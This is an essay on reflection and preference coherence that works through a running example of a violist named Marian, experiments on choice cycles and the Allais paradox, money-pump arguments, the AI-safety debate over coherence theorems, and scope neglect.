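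To tell whether someone's values have changed, it helps to ask what they would have said earlier if they had known the facts, as with the man who made an exception for self-defence. Suppose a man wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates, and loses interest when he finds it empty. He would have lost interest as soon as someone told him it was empty, and he still likes chocolate as much as before. But before her daughter's birth, Marian would have put music first even if she had known exactly how much time a child would take, so her values did change. A critic may say that only shallow values change, and that someone who learns to love poetry may simply have found a new source of the pleasure he always wanted. Ammann replies that this theory rules nothing out, because a critic can always invent a deeper value to explain away any change.

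### Always wanting one more year

Short-term and long-term preferences can conflict even when neither is a passing mood. In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong imagines someone who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but always wants to live until next year. Acting on the second preference every year would mean living for ever. Armstrong concludes that such a person is not an idealised agent, whose choices all serve one set of preferences.

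At forty, the man can satisfy both wishes, but at a hundred he has to give up one of them. Suppose that at sixty he pays a lawyer £500 to draw up an instruction refusing life-extending treatment after his hundredth birthday, and at ninety-nine he pays another £500 to cancel it. Each payment made sense to him at the time, but together they form a money pump, leaving him £1,000 poorer and otherwise in the same position as if he had done nothing.

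He may have had one coherent set of preferences at sixty and another at ninety-nine, as Marian did before and after her daughter's birth, so this doesn't prove that his preferences were contradictory at either age. But the man in Armstrong's case, unlike Marian, can see the change coming. If he knows at sixty that he will want to go on living at every age, and still doesn't want to live past a hundred, he already disagrees with his future self. He could use Ainslie's method, treating each extra year as a precedent for all the rest, which would favour the limit. He would still need some reason to trust what he prefers when he considers his whole life over what he prefers in each year.

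Armstrong considers asking the man which preference he would like to follow, but this is a question about his meta-preferences, and he may not have formed any. Armstrong imagines two philosophers, one who argues for following his long-term preferences and one who argues for following his short-term ones. Whichever he meets first will convince him for good. Someone who arranges his appointments can't avoid choosing his preferences for him, even if they want only to give him what he prefers. Armstrong had in mind an AI that has to help people while it is still learning what they want.

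One reader suggested telling the man that his view will depend on whom he meets first, showing him both outcomes and asking what he thinks of that. This would help if he had an opinion about how such questions should be settled. Others doubted that most people have preferences about preferences more than two levels up. In their experience, people who can't ignore or explain away a clash between their values usually decide by their feelings and what the people around them think.

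## What people do when shown that their preferences clash

The prediction that reflection would make Marian's values fit together can be partly tested. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have looked for clashes in people's choices, pointed them out and let people choose again. Most of these experiments use gambles for small sums of money. Decision theory has exact rules for choosing among gambles, so an experimenter can show people precisely where they broke one.

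### How often people choose in circles

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, experimenters have been challenging the standard theory of choice under uncertainty since the mid-1960s. The best-known experiment on cycles is one that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7 in 24 |
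| b | $4.75 | 8 in 24 |
| c | $4.50 | 9 in 24 |
| d | $4.25 | 10 in 24 |
| e | $4.00 | 11 in 24 |

Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so nobody could read them exactly. The chances of neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so a person may ignore the difference and take the larger prize. A person who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in chances between a and e is obvious, so she chooses e over a, which completes a cycle. Tversky gave 18 students a preliminary test and picked eight who showed some tendency to do this. He then offered each of them every pair 20 times, and most of the eight produced the cycle.

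People seldom made the same choice all 20 times, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if someone chose it more than half the time. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that this method can find cycles in people who never have cyclical preferences. Suppose Marian's ranking of three ways to spend an evening varies with her mood. On a third of evenings she ranks the viola first, then a book, then a film. On another third the order is book, film, viola, and on the rest it is film, viola, book. Her ranking is coherent every evening. But over a year she would choose the viola over the book two-thirds of the time, the book over the film two-thirds of the time, and the film over the viola two-thirds of the time. (Majority voting among several criteria can produce the same pattern.)

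Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the results were compatible with coherent rankings that vary from moment to moment. But choices can sometimes meet this standard very easily. If someone took the larger prize three times out of four in each neighbouring pair of Tversky's gambles, varying rankings could explain any pattern of choices between a and e. The reanalysis therefore shows that the evidence for cyclical preferences is weaker than it looked, but it doesn't show that people lack them. It also does little to help anyone extrapolate Marian's preferences, because if her ranking changes from one evening to the next, her reflection has no single starting point.

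### Savage's change of mind

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, is the most famous person to have revised his preferences after seeing that they clashed. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave him some hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. He later restated the problem as two choices between lotteries with 100 tickets:

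| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, risky | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people play safe in the first choice and take the risk in the second, as Savage did at first. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore such tickets, and without them the two choices are identical. Savage convinced himself that he had made an error and changed his second answer to the safer option. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine his reasoning in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable, since a guaranteed fortune has a special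 appeal.

Savage faced the kind of clash that Rawls described, between a principle and a particular judgement, and he kept the principle. Many theorists in the 1960s expected other people to do the same once it was explained to them. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Few people changed their answers, and the most common pattern of choices still violated the principle.

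Two economists at the University of Osnabrück recently repeated this test with 147 people and real money. Subjects who had broken the sure-thing principle read an argument for following it, while those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Both groups then made the same two choices again.

| Before the argument | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
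| Followed the principle (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Broke the principle (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

Altogether, 65 people (44 per cent) changed sides, but the number who broke the principle rose only from 60 to 61. Savage's argument persuaded 53 per cent of its readers to follow the principle. Allais's argument persuaded 36 per cent of its readers to adopt the pattern he defended, and two more people broke the principle in the opposite way, by taking the risk first and then playing safe.

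Before the arguments, the two ways of breaking the principle were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the opposite one, for which the economists knew of no good argument. People seem to have given up choices they couldn't defend and kept or adopted ones they could, whether or not those choices fitted the principle.

Savage's argument persuaded 32 people to become consistent, and Allais's persuaded about as many to go the other way. An experimenter who had presented only Savage's argument might have concluded that reflection favours coherence. The result is a mild version of Armstrong's story about two philosophers, in which a man accepts the view of whichever one he meets first, though more than half of the subjects here stayed on the side they had started on.

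### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

The people in Osnabrück read arguments written by someone else, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, confronted people with rules they had accepted themselves. Their 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

First, the subjects considered a series of rules for choosing among gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they said whether they would rather have it choose for them or choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard ones from decision theory. Another six were their opposites, such as a rule that picks C over A for anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. The subjects then made 33 choices, many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the standard rules. Finally, they saw any choices that broke a rule they had accepted, displayed next to that rule. They could drop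 the rule, change their choices, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

On average, about 85 per cent of subjects accepted each standard rule, and about 10 per cent accepted its opposite. Subjects who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what subjects did about the clashes.

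| Rule | Clashes | Left the clash alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if A is best of A, B and C, A beats B | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Consistency: choose the same way whenever a pair comes up | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chances of a high prize | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
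| Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options changes nothing | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both options share changes nothing | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

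Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that people often regard their own violations of standard rules as mistakes. When people resolved a clash between a choice and a rule, they changed the choice almost four times as often as they dropped the rule. But they left more than a third of the clashes unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of these. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay a dollar to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33 per cent of clashes unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

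Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. In the overall result, rules tested by more gambles had counted for more, as had people with more clashes. Bayle and colleagues used a method that corrected for much of this and looked at each rule separately. They found clear evidence for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, that people were more willing to change their choices to follow the standard rule than to follow its opposite.

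For some of the other rules, there were too few data to tell. Subjects repaired 79 per cent of their clashes with the consistency rule, but they had only seven clashes with its opposite, so the comparison means little. The result for independence, the rule that Allais's problem tests, is more informative. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested this rule online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of clashes with independence and the same share of clashes with its opposite. Some of them may have been willing to follow any rule they were shown.

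Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. This time 78 per cent accepted the rule, but 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent accepted both. Many of them were probably confused or not paying attention. People who broke the rule after accepting it changed their choices to follow it in 21 per cent of cases on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The corresponding figures in the original laboratory experiment were 71 and 17 per cent. People online still favoured the rule over its opposite, but they usually didn't resolve the conflict.

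### Breaking a rule on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design in ways that made it easier for people to reject the standard rules. They left out the opposite rules, because a sensible rule may look better next to an absurd one. They also used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules, and let everyone reconsider all the relevant choices, including people who had never accepted the rule. In one choice, a random draw determined which column of this table would apply:

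| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. L1 offers a 62 per cent chance of at least €9 and L2 only 58 per cent, so the dominance rule favours L1. But if the draw falls in the last column, someone who took L1 gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might choose L2. When Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people the same choice with smaller prizes in 1992, 42 per cent chose L2.

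Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person later changed her choices to fit the rule and ended up accepting it, and as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. Nearly 70 per cent of the violations that clearly fit one of these definitions were intentional. The researchers could classify almost half of their subjects. Of these, 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent broke rules only by mistake, and 52 per cent (about a quarter of all subjects) broke at least one rule on purpose.

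The two experiments give such different results partly because the researchers chose different gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted gambles that would produce as many violations as possible, while Herweg and colleagues wanted ones where a person might have a reason for the violation. Neither set is a fair sample of the choices people make in life, so we can't use either study to estimate how much of their ordinary inconsistency people would disown on reflection.

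But the people who broke rules on purpose show that reflection doesn't always make preferences coherent. They considered the rule, looked at their own choices and kept the choices, like the pianist who sees no harm in going round in circles. Some of them may have been more consistent than they looked, since a choice can break a rule about money and still fit a coherent ranking of outcomes that include both money and regret.

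### Reconsidering choices about retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave people several chances to deal with each clash, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck gave them one. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, which differed in how much money they might provide each year from the age of 65. The same investments appeared in different forms. For example, a 25 per cent chance might appear on one screen as a single risk and on another as two 50 per cent chances in a row.

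When a student answered two versions of a question differently, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. Students who had chosen in a cycle could rank the options or decline to. Of the later participants, 237 came back after two to four weeks and repeated the procedure. At the start, these students had 22.4 per cent of the possible inconsistencies between versions of a question and 38.1 per cent of the possible cycles. By the end of the second session, they had 8.4 and 5.3 per cent.

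These are the largest improvements in any of the experiments, perhaps partly because of how Benjamin and colleagues explained the rules. They split the independence rule, which is hard to grasp, into six simpler ones and used only probabilities of 25 and 50 per cent. This supports the idea that people often leave a clash alone because they don't understand it. However, the final figures were collected just after a second round of prompting, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have lasted without it.

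The students' choices became less erratic. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that the students became more or less cautious on average, but their estimates were imprecise. If average caution did stay roughly the same, reflection mostly removed errors, which would fit the view that it corrects what people report about their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

The students didn't become more consistent in following one of the rules, which requires people to ignore what might have happened but didn't. This is similar to Herweg and colleagues' finding, because avoiding regret also means comparing what one has with what one might have had. If people keep making such comparisons after seeing that doing so breaks a rule, they may simply care about what might have been.

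### Conviction and compliance

A student who is shown two of her answers side by side and asked whether they make sense together can guess that the experimenter thinks something is wrong. She may change one to be cooperative or to avoid looking foolish. All the researchers knew this and tried to guard against it.

Benjamin and colleagues often invited students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students who attended both sessions changed only 1.9 per cent of these pairs, compared with 46.0 per cent of inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers merely because they had been asked to reconsider. But students who wanted to look consistent would also leave consistent pairs alone, so this comparison can't show whether students changed inconsistent answers for that reason or because they sincerely believed they had made a mistake.

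The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment have the same limitation. They show that most of the students in the laboratory didn't accept whatever rule they were offered, but people may still have accepted transitivity because they thought a sensible person would. The best evidence against mere compliance comes from Osnabrück, where Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did. People who only wanted to please the experimenter should have accepted both equally often. One of the economists also ran an experiment in which some people read both arguments and others read only the one against their own choices, and the two groups were about equally likely to switch.

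In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. The test uses puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored above average did each about equally often. Those who changed their choices took 28 seconds to make their first click, while those who dropped the rule took 41. If careful thought led people to accept independence, we would expect the opposite pattern. But speed can also be a sign of a strong preference, so these results aren't decisive.

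One participant said that the choices that clashed with the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to match it. This person may have had no ranking of the gambles in those choices, rather than correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure. Someone with no ranking of two gambles can let a rule decide without giving up anything she wanted. Marian might do the same with the orchestra post and her present life, if she had a rule she trusted. Her preferences would then be more coherent, but she would have created some of them by adopting the rule.

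### Order effects in moral judgement

Rawls had moral principles and judgements in mind, and people may revise these differently from choices about gambles. In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers, whose job is to think carefully about such things, as well as other academics and members of the public, to judge pairs of moral cases, and varied the order of the cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them in one case by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing someone into its path. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first.

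The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles they accepted afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. A wish to be consistent may have made the problem worse. Suppose that a philosopher judges the two trolley cases alike only because she read about the push first. If she then rejects the principle that would distinguish them, her principles fit her judgements, but both depend on the order of the questions. Much like Marian under the rule with two fixed points, she reaches a result that depends on where her reflection starts.

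In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection makes people's judgements depend less on the order and wording of cases. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This didn't reduce the effect of order, or the effect of wording on judgements of a medical programme. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were just as susceptible, as were those who said they already had a stable opinion.

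The delay was brief, and a longer discussion might have had more effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also didn't show anyone how the order had affected their answers, whereas Benjamin and colleagues showed students exactly where their choices differed. But an order effect is hard to show to the person who has it, because a philosopher who saw the cases in only one order may have answered consistently. The bias appears only when researchers compare her group with another. Someone who reflects by finding and repairing clashes among her own answers will miss errors of this kind.

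### Repairing one clash and settling the rest

Even if people repaired every clash sincerely, we would learn little from the experiments about conflicts such as Marian's. Someone choosing between gambles usually wants more money and has some attitude to risk. If she finds that she misread a probability, she can change her answer without giving up anything she cares about. The man who wants to treat his friends as equals and also to dominate them can't resolve his conflict that way, and he may still want both after he sees the contradiction clearly.

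Resolving clashes one at a time may also create new ones. Suppose Marian prefers a concert to the food bank, the food bank to lunch with her sister, and lunch to the concert. She also prefers lunch to staying in, and staying in to either the concert or the food bank. An experimenter who knows only about the first three plans points out the cycle among them, and would count any change that removes it as a success. If Marian decides that she prefers lunch to the food bank, she can rank all four plans, with lunch first, then staying in, the concert and the food bank. If she decides instead that she prefers the concert to lunch, she removes the original cycle but creates a new one, in which she prefers the concert to lunch, lunch to staying in, and staying in to the concert.

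People in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could have created new clashes while repairing old ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck listed the clashes before the revisions began, so they didn't show people any new ones. Benjamin and colleagues did repeat their procedure, and they found no sign that students became less consistent again as a session went on. That is encouraging, but their students were choosing only among a few related investments.

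Nobody has yet tested whether a person's values as a whole ever reach a stable state. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about their families, work, money and moral principles, and keep showing them the clashes, including any that their own revisions created. They would also need to vary the order in which people saw the clashes and the arguments, to see whether those who started with similar values ended up with the same ones. Months later, they would have to check, without prompting anyone, whether people still held the values they had settled on.

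## Whether inner conflict is a reason to change one's values

When people see that their preferences clash, some revise them and some don't. This doesn't settle whether they have any reason to. Decision theorists have argued that a person does have a reason if her preferences are circular, so that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a trader could charge her for a series of swaps that leaves her with what she started with.

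### The money pump

Suppose Marian prefers mushroom pizza to olive, olive to ham, and ham to mushroom. She has been served mushroom. For a cent, the waiter offers to swap it for ham, and she accepts. For another cent he offers to swap the ham for olive, and for a third he offers to swap the olive for mushroom. She accepts both times and ends up with her original pizza and three cents less, and the waiter could then repeat the same trades.

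The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends this kind of argument at length in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Applied to Marian, it has six premises:

1. Each of her preferences is strong enough that she would pay a cent to act on it.
2. She accepts any trade that she prefers to refusing.
3. A trader could therefore arrange offers that leave her with her original pizza and less money.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing.
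5. If preferences would force someone to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
6. A person with irrational preferences has a reason to change them.

Gustafsson defends versions of the first five premises. The sixth goes beyond his argument, because he is asking only what rationality requires of preferences, but we need it to conclude that Marian should change. The first premise is fairly hard to dispute. If she prefers ham to mushroom at all, there should be some amount of money she would pay to get ham, and if even a cent is too much, the waiter can ask her to wait ten seconds instead.

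### Foresight

Marian didn't know which offers were coming, and losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. If she had known, she could have worked backwards from the last offer. She would trade olive for mushroom, so accepting the second trade would eventually bring her back to mushroom, while refusing it would leave her with ham. She prefers ham to mushroom, so she would make only the first trade and get ham for a cent, which she thinks is a good bargain.

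Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this objection in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) by imagining a trader who repeats any offer that the customer refuses. Working backwards then leads her to accept every trade. But the calculation assumes that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after making a mistake, and she might not. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this assumption. In a version of their pump with pizzas, the waiter announces three offers in advance and stops as soon as Marian accepts one:

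- She can pay a cent to keep her mushroom pizza.
- If she declines, she can swap it for olive, free of charge.
- If she declines again, she can swap it for ham, free of charge.

Marian would accept the last offer, because she prefers ham to mushroom. Her second decision is therefore between olive and ham, and she would choose olive. Her first decision is then between olive for free and mushroom for one cent, and she pays the cent for mushroom. She has paid for a pizza she already had, although she knew about all three offers and could have kept it for free by declining them.

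Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes a case in which the customer doesn't need to predict her own choices. Suppose Marian has one pizza of each kind, and the waiter offers all three swaps for a cent each. Giving up a mushroom pizza for a second ham one seems worth a cent to her whatever she does about the other two swaps, and she reasons the same way about those. She makes all three swaps, pays three cents and still has one pizza of each kind. This works only if she prefers ham to mushroom however many of each she has. Dougherty concedes that it doesn't work against people whose preferences are circular only among single items. It also couldn't be used on Marian's choice of career, because she can't hold three careers and swap them one at a time.

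### Refusing to trade

Marian could decide at the start to keep her pizza and then refuse every offer. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and described it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves, much like the bargain that Ainslie calls the will. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), the main doubt is whether people are psychologically capable of it. Rabinowicz accepted that nobody could exploit a resolute person but denied that rationality requires resoluteness.

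Gustafsson rejects this defence because he thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Once Marian has reached the offer of ham, her earlier plan gives her no reason to keep a pizza she likes less. But if she can stick to the plan anyway, she can protect her money without changing her preferences. She has to act against one of them, which may be easier than getting rid of it.

She might also refuse because she would hate to pay for something she could have had free. To her, "mushroom" and "mushroom that I was tricked into paying for" are then different outcomes, and she may rank the second below olive. Gustafsson replies that if people could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would count as inconsistent. He allows only distinctions that it is rational to care about, and he argues that this isn't one. Many people do mind being cheated, even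 out of a cent, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't. But this defence works only for people who mind enough to refuse the trade.

### How rarely anyone meets an exploiter

People with circular preferences rarely meet anyone who exploits them with a money pump. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He says the argument isn't meant to show that circular preferences are likely to do any harm, which weakens the case for changing them. If Marian expects to lose three cents once in her life, sorting out her preferences about pizza isn't worth her time.

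Circular preferences can do harm without an exploiter, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in agony, and he would rather be at 0 with nothing.

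Quinn thought most people were in a similar position, since one more bite never makes anyone look fatter. Marian may find that one more rehearsal never makes a noticeable difference to her daughter, although a hundred more would. This gives her a good reason to act, but she could set a limit on rehearsals and keep to it while still caring about both her music and her daughter.

### From a loss to a reason for change

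By Marian's own standards, each swap was an improvement worth more than the cent she paid for it. Adding up the three improvements suggests that she came out ahead, but comparing where she ended with where she began suggests that she lost three cents. A sceptic can ask why she should trust the second comparison and change her taste in pizza to fit it.

The best answer is that every way of removing the circle supports the second comparison. Whichever of her three preferences Marian gave up, she would look back on the swaps as a waste of three cents. This gives her some reason to give up one of them, but not a reason to choose any particular one. Mushroom comes first if she drops her preference for ham over mushroom, ham if she drops olive over ham, and olive if she drops mushroom over olive.

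The argument also assumes that her preferences stay the same. If her tastes changed, she could pay a cent for ham on Monday, for olive on Tuesday and for mushroom on Wednesday, and still have coherent preferences on each day. Gustafsson's argument therefore gives her no reason to keep the same values for life.

### Why gaps are harder to exploit than cycles

Marian ranks neither the orchestra post nor her present life above the other, even when the post pays £500 a year more. Suppose she holds a contract for the post at the higher salary. She gives it up to keep her present life, then gives up her present life for the post at the lower salary. Her preferences permitted both choices, but together the choices cost her £500 a year.

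But her preferences didn't require either choice, whereas with the pizzas she wanted every swap. She might have stopped after the first choice, and then a trader would only have exchanged one thing for another.

People can lose in this way without a trader. In John Broome's example, which is also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and the two aren't equally good either. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back when he gets there. But by then he has damaged Isaac's trust, so he would have done better to stay at home.

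Gustafsson constructs a money pump that forces people with gaps in their preferences to pay. The exploiter asks for a small fee to go away. If the customer refuses, he makes further offers that might leave her with a larger loss and can't leave her with anything she prefers to paying the fee. A cautious customer would pay. This argument relies on ten assumptions, while the argument against cyclic preferences relies on six. One of the ten is that she should ignore what she has already turned down.

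Someone who takes past choices into account can avoid this. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) suggested never choosing an option that one ranks below something one has already turned down. Having given up the post with the extra £500, Marian would then refuse the post without it. Gustafsson would say that she is letting a sunk cost influence her. But she doesn't prefer the post to her present life, so the policy never makes her act against a preference, whereas someone with cyclic preferences who refuses to trade does. The policy can still be hard to live by. Once Abraham had set out, it would forbid him to turn back, so he would have to treat leaving home as the real decision.

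### A committee that trades by unanimous consent

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed picturing an agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles as a committee in which each member has a utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if no member objects. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and another prefers mushroom to pepperoni, the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

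Such a committee can't trade in a circle. Each trade must raise at least one member's score without lowering anyone else's, so no series of trades can return all the scores to where they began. Wentworth also showed that a large enough committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. Each option gets a score on several dimensions, one for each member, and one option beats another exactly when it scores higher on all of them. Mathematicians call the smallest number of dimensions needed the "order dimension".

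A reader objected that gaps can also come from ignorance or too little time to think, without any inner agents. This is fair, but the committee can still be a useful description of Marian's choices even if nothing in her brain corresponds to its members.

The veto can keep Marian in a job that is worse than at least one of the others, however she weighs her two values. The touring orchestra scored 10 for music and 2 for family life, the local school 2 and 10, and the distant theatre 3 and 3. If she has the theatre job, the family member vetoes the orchestra and the music member vetoes the school, so she stays at the theatre.

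In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth described a counterargument by Nate Soares that persuaded him to revise his view. The members could make a contract to toss a coin between the orchestra and the school, and each could then expect a score of 6 instead of 3. Soares argued that enough contracts of this kind would fill the gaps in the committee's preferences, and it would come to act like an agent with a single complete set.

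The coin need not be fair, however, because both members gain from any lottery that gives the orchestra a chance between one in eight and seven in eight. The music member would want a chance near the top of this range and the family member one near the bottom, so they would have to bargain. Even if contracts would complete Marian's preferences, they could do so in many ways, and her present values don't determine which. She may also dislike leaving her career to a lottery, and the contract would have to take that preference into account.

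### What the coherence theorems prove

This debate began among people who work on AI safety, who often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that an advanced AI would act as if it maximised expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These theorems supposedly show that any other agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy.

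Thornley argued that no theorem proves this. In the best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences must be complete, meaning that they have no gaps, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They must also satisfy independence, the rule that Allais's problem tests, and continuity, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. The theorem doesn't cover dominated strategies. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

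One critic replied that by this standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, because Kenneth Arrow's theorem also depends on assumptions that people can reject. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from the writers he was criticising. The critic is right that all theorems rest on assumptions, but a theorem that assumes Marian's preferences have no gaps can't help to settle whether she has a reason to fill them.

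Later in 2023, Sami Petersen proved that an agent with gaps but no cycles can avoid dominated strategies. The agent compares whole plans at the start and discards any that it ranks below another. From then on, it makes only moves that continue a plan it kept. Petersen also argued that an agent can follow this rule without acting as though its preferences were complete. If so, Soares's contracts are not the only way for an agent to avoid losses. Marian could plan carefully and remain undecided between music and family for the rest of her life, without ever following a plan that she ranks below another available to her.

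### Multiplying or dividing one's concern

Even when people agree that two attitudes don't fit together, they may disagree about which one should change. The most discussed example comes from a survey that William Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993. They asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group was told that the money would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively. That is about 4 cents a bird in the first group and 0.04 cents in the third.

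Psychologists call this scope neglect. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and offer an amount based on how that image makes them feel, which hardly depends on the number of birds.

Critics found faults in the survey. The researchers had recruited people in shopping malls and told them what share of the bird population was at risk, which was "much less than 1 per cent" for the smallest number and about 2 per cent for the largest. Someone who paid attention to the percentages may have thought the problem minor whichever of the three numbers they saw. In 1997 Richard Carson listed more than thirty surveys in which people did offer significantly more for a larger benefit. We also wouldn't expect offers to rise in proportion to the number of birds, since a hundred times $80 is $8,000, more than most people could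 spare. Each person saw only one number, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves.

But individuals can find a similar clash in themselves. Suppose Marian would pay £3 to have one oiled bird cleaned and £80 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky advises people in such cases to "shut up and multiply". If one bird is worth £3 to her, then 200,000 are worth £600,000, and she should care about them far more than she feels she does. In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why people shouldn't divide instead. If 200,000 birds are worth £80 to her, then one bird is worth 0.04p, and she shouldn't pay £3 to have it cleaned.

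Either change would make her attitudes consistent, so wanting consistency gives her no reason to choose one over the other. People who favour multiplying usually say that we can imagine one victim well but not large numbers, so the feeling about one bird is more trustworthy. People who favour dividing can answer that fund-raisers use single victims to manipulate people, as one did to Marian with a photograph of a child.

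A better argument for multiplying is that the last bird suffers as much as the first, and that Marian, if asked, would say its suffering mattered as much. This moral judgement carries weight only because she holds it. She might also find that her £3 came from a different value, such as a wish not to abandon an animal in front of her. In that case neither value needs adjusting, and she shouldn't calculate one from the other.

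### Wholeheartedness and ambivalence

Frankfurt thought inner division was bad for a person even if it never cost her money. In essays from 1987 onwards, he called someone wholehearted if she stood fully behind one side of a conflict. She might still feel the opposing desire, but she would treat it as something to resist. He called someone ambivalent if she stood behind both sides, and he described ambivalence as a disease of the will, comparing it to contradicting oneself in thought. Whatever an ambivalent person does, she betrays something she stands for, so she can't be satisfied with herself.

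Some theories of well-being could support him. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes a theory on which it is good for people to realise their values and bad for them to fail, in proportion to how much each value matters to them. On this theory, valuing something includes seeing one's attachment to it as part of who one is and wants to be. Suppose the man who wants both to treat his friends as equals and to dominate them gives these values weights of 6 and 4. When he treats a friend as an equal, he gains 6 and loses 4. If he no longer wanted to dominate, he would gain 6 and lose nothing. By the same arithmetic, however, anyone could improve her life by dropping any value she found hard to realise, and few people would want Marian to give up the food bank for that reason. Raibley notes that it is difficult to change what one really cares about, which limits how often people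 could do this but doesn't explain what would be wrong with it.

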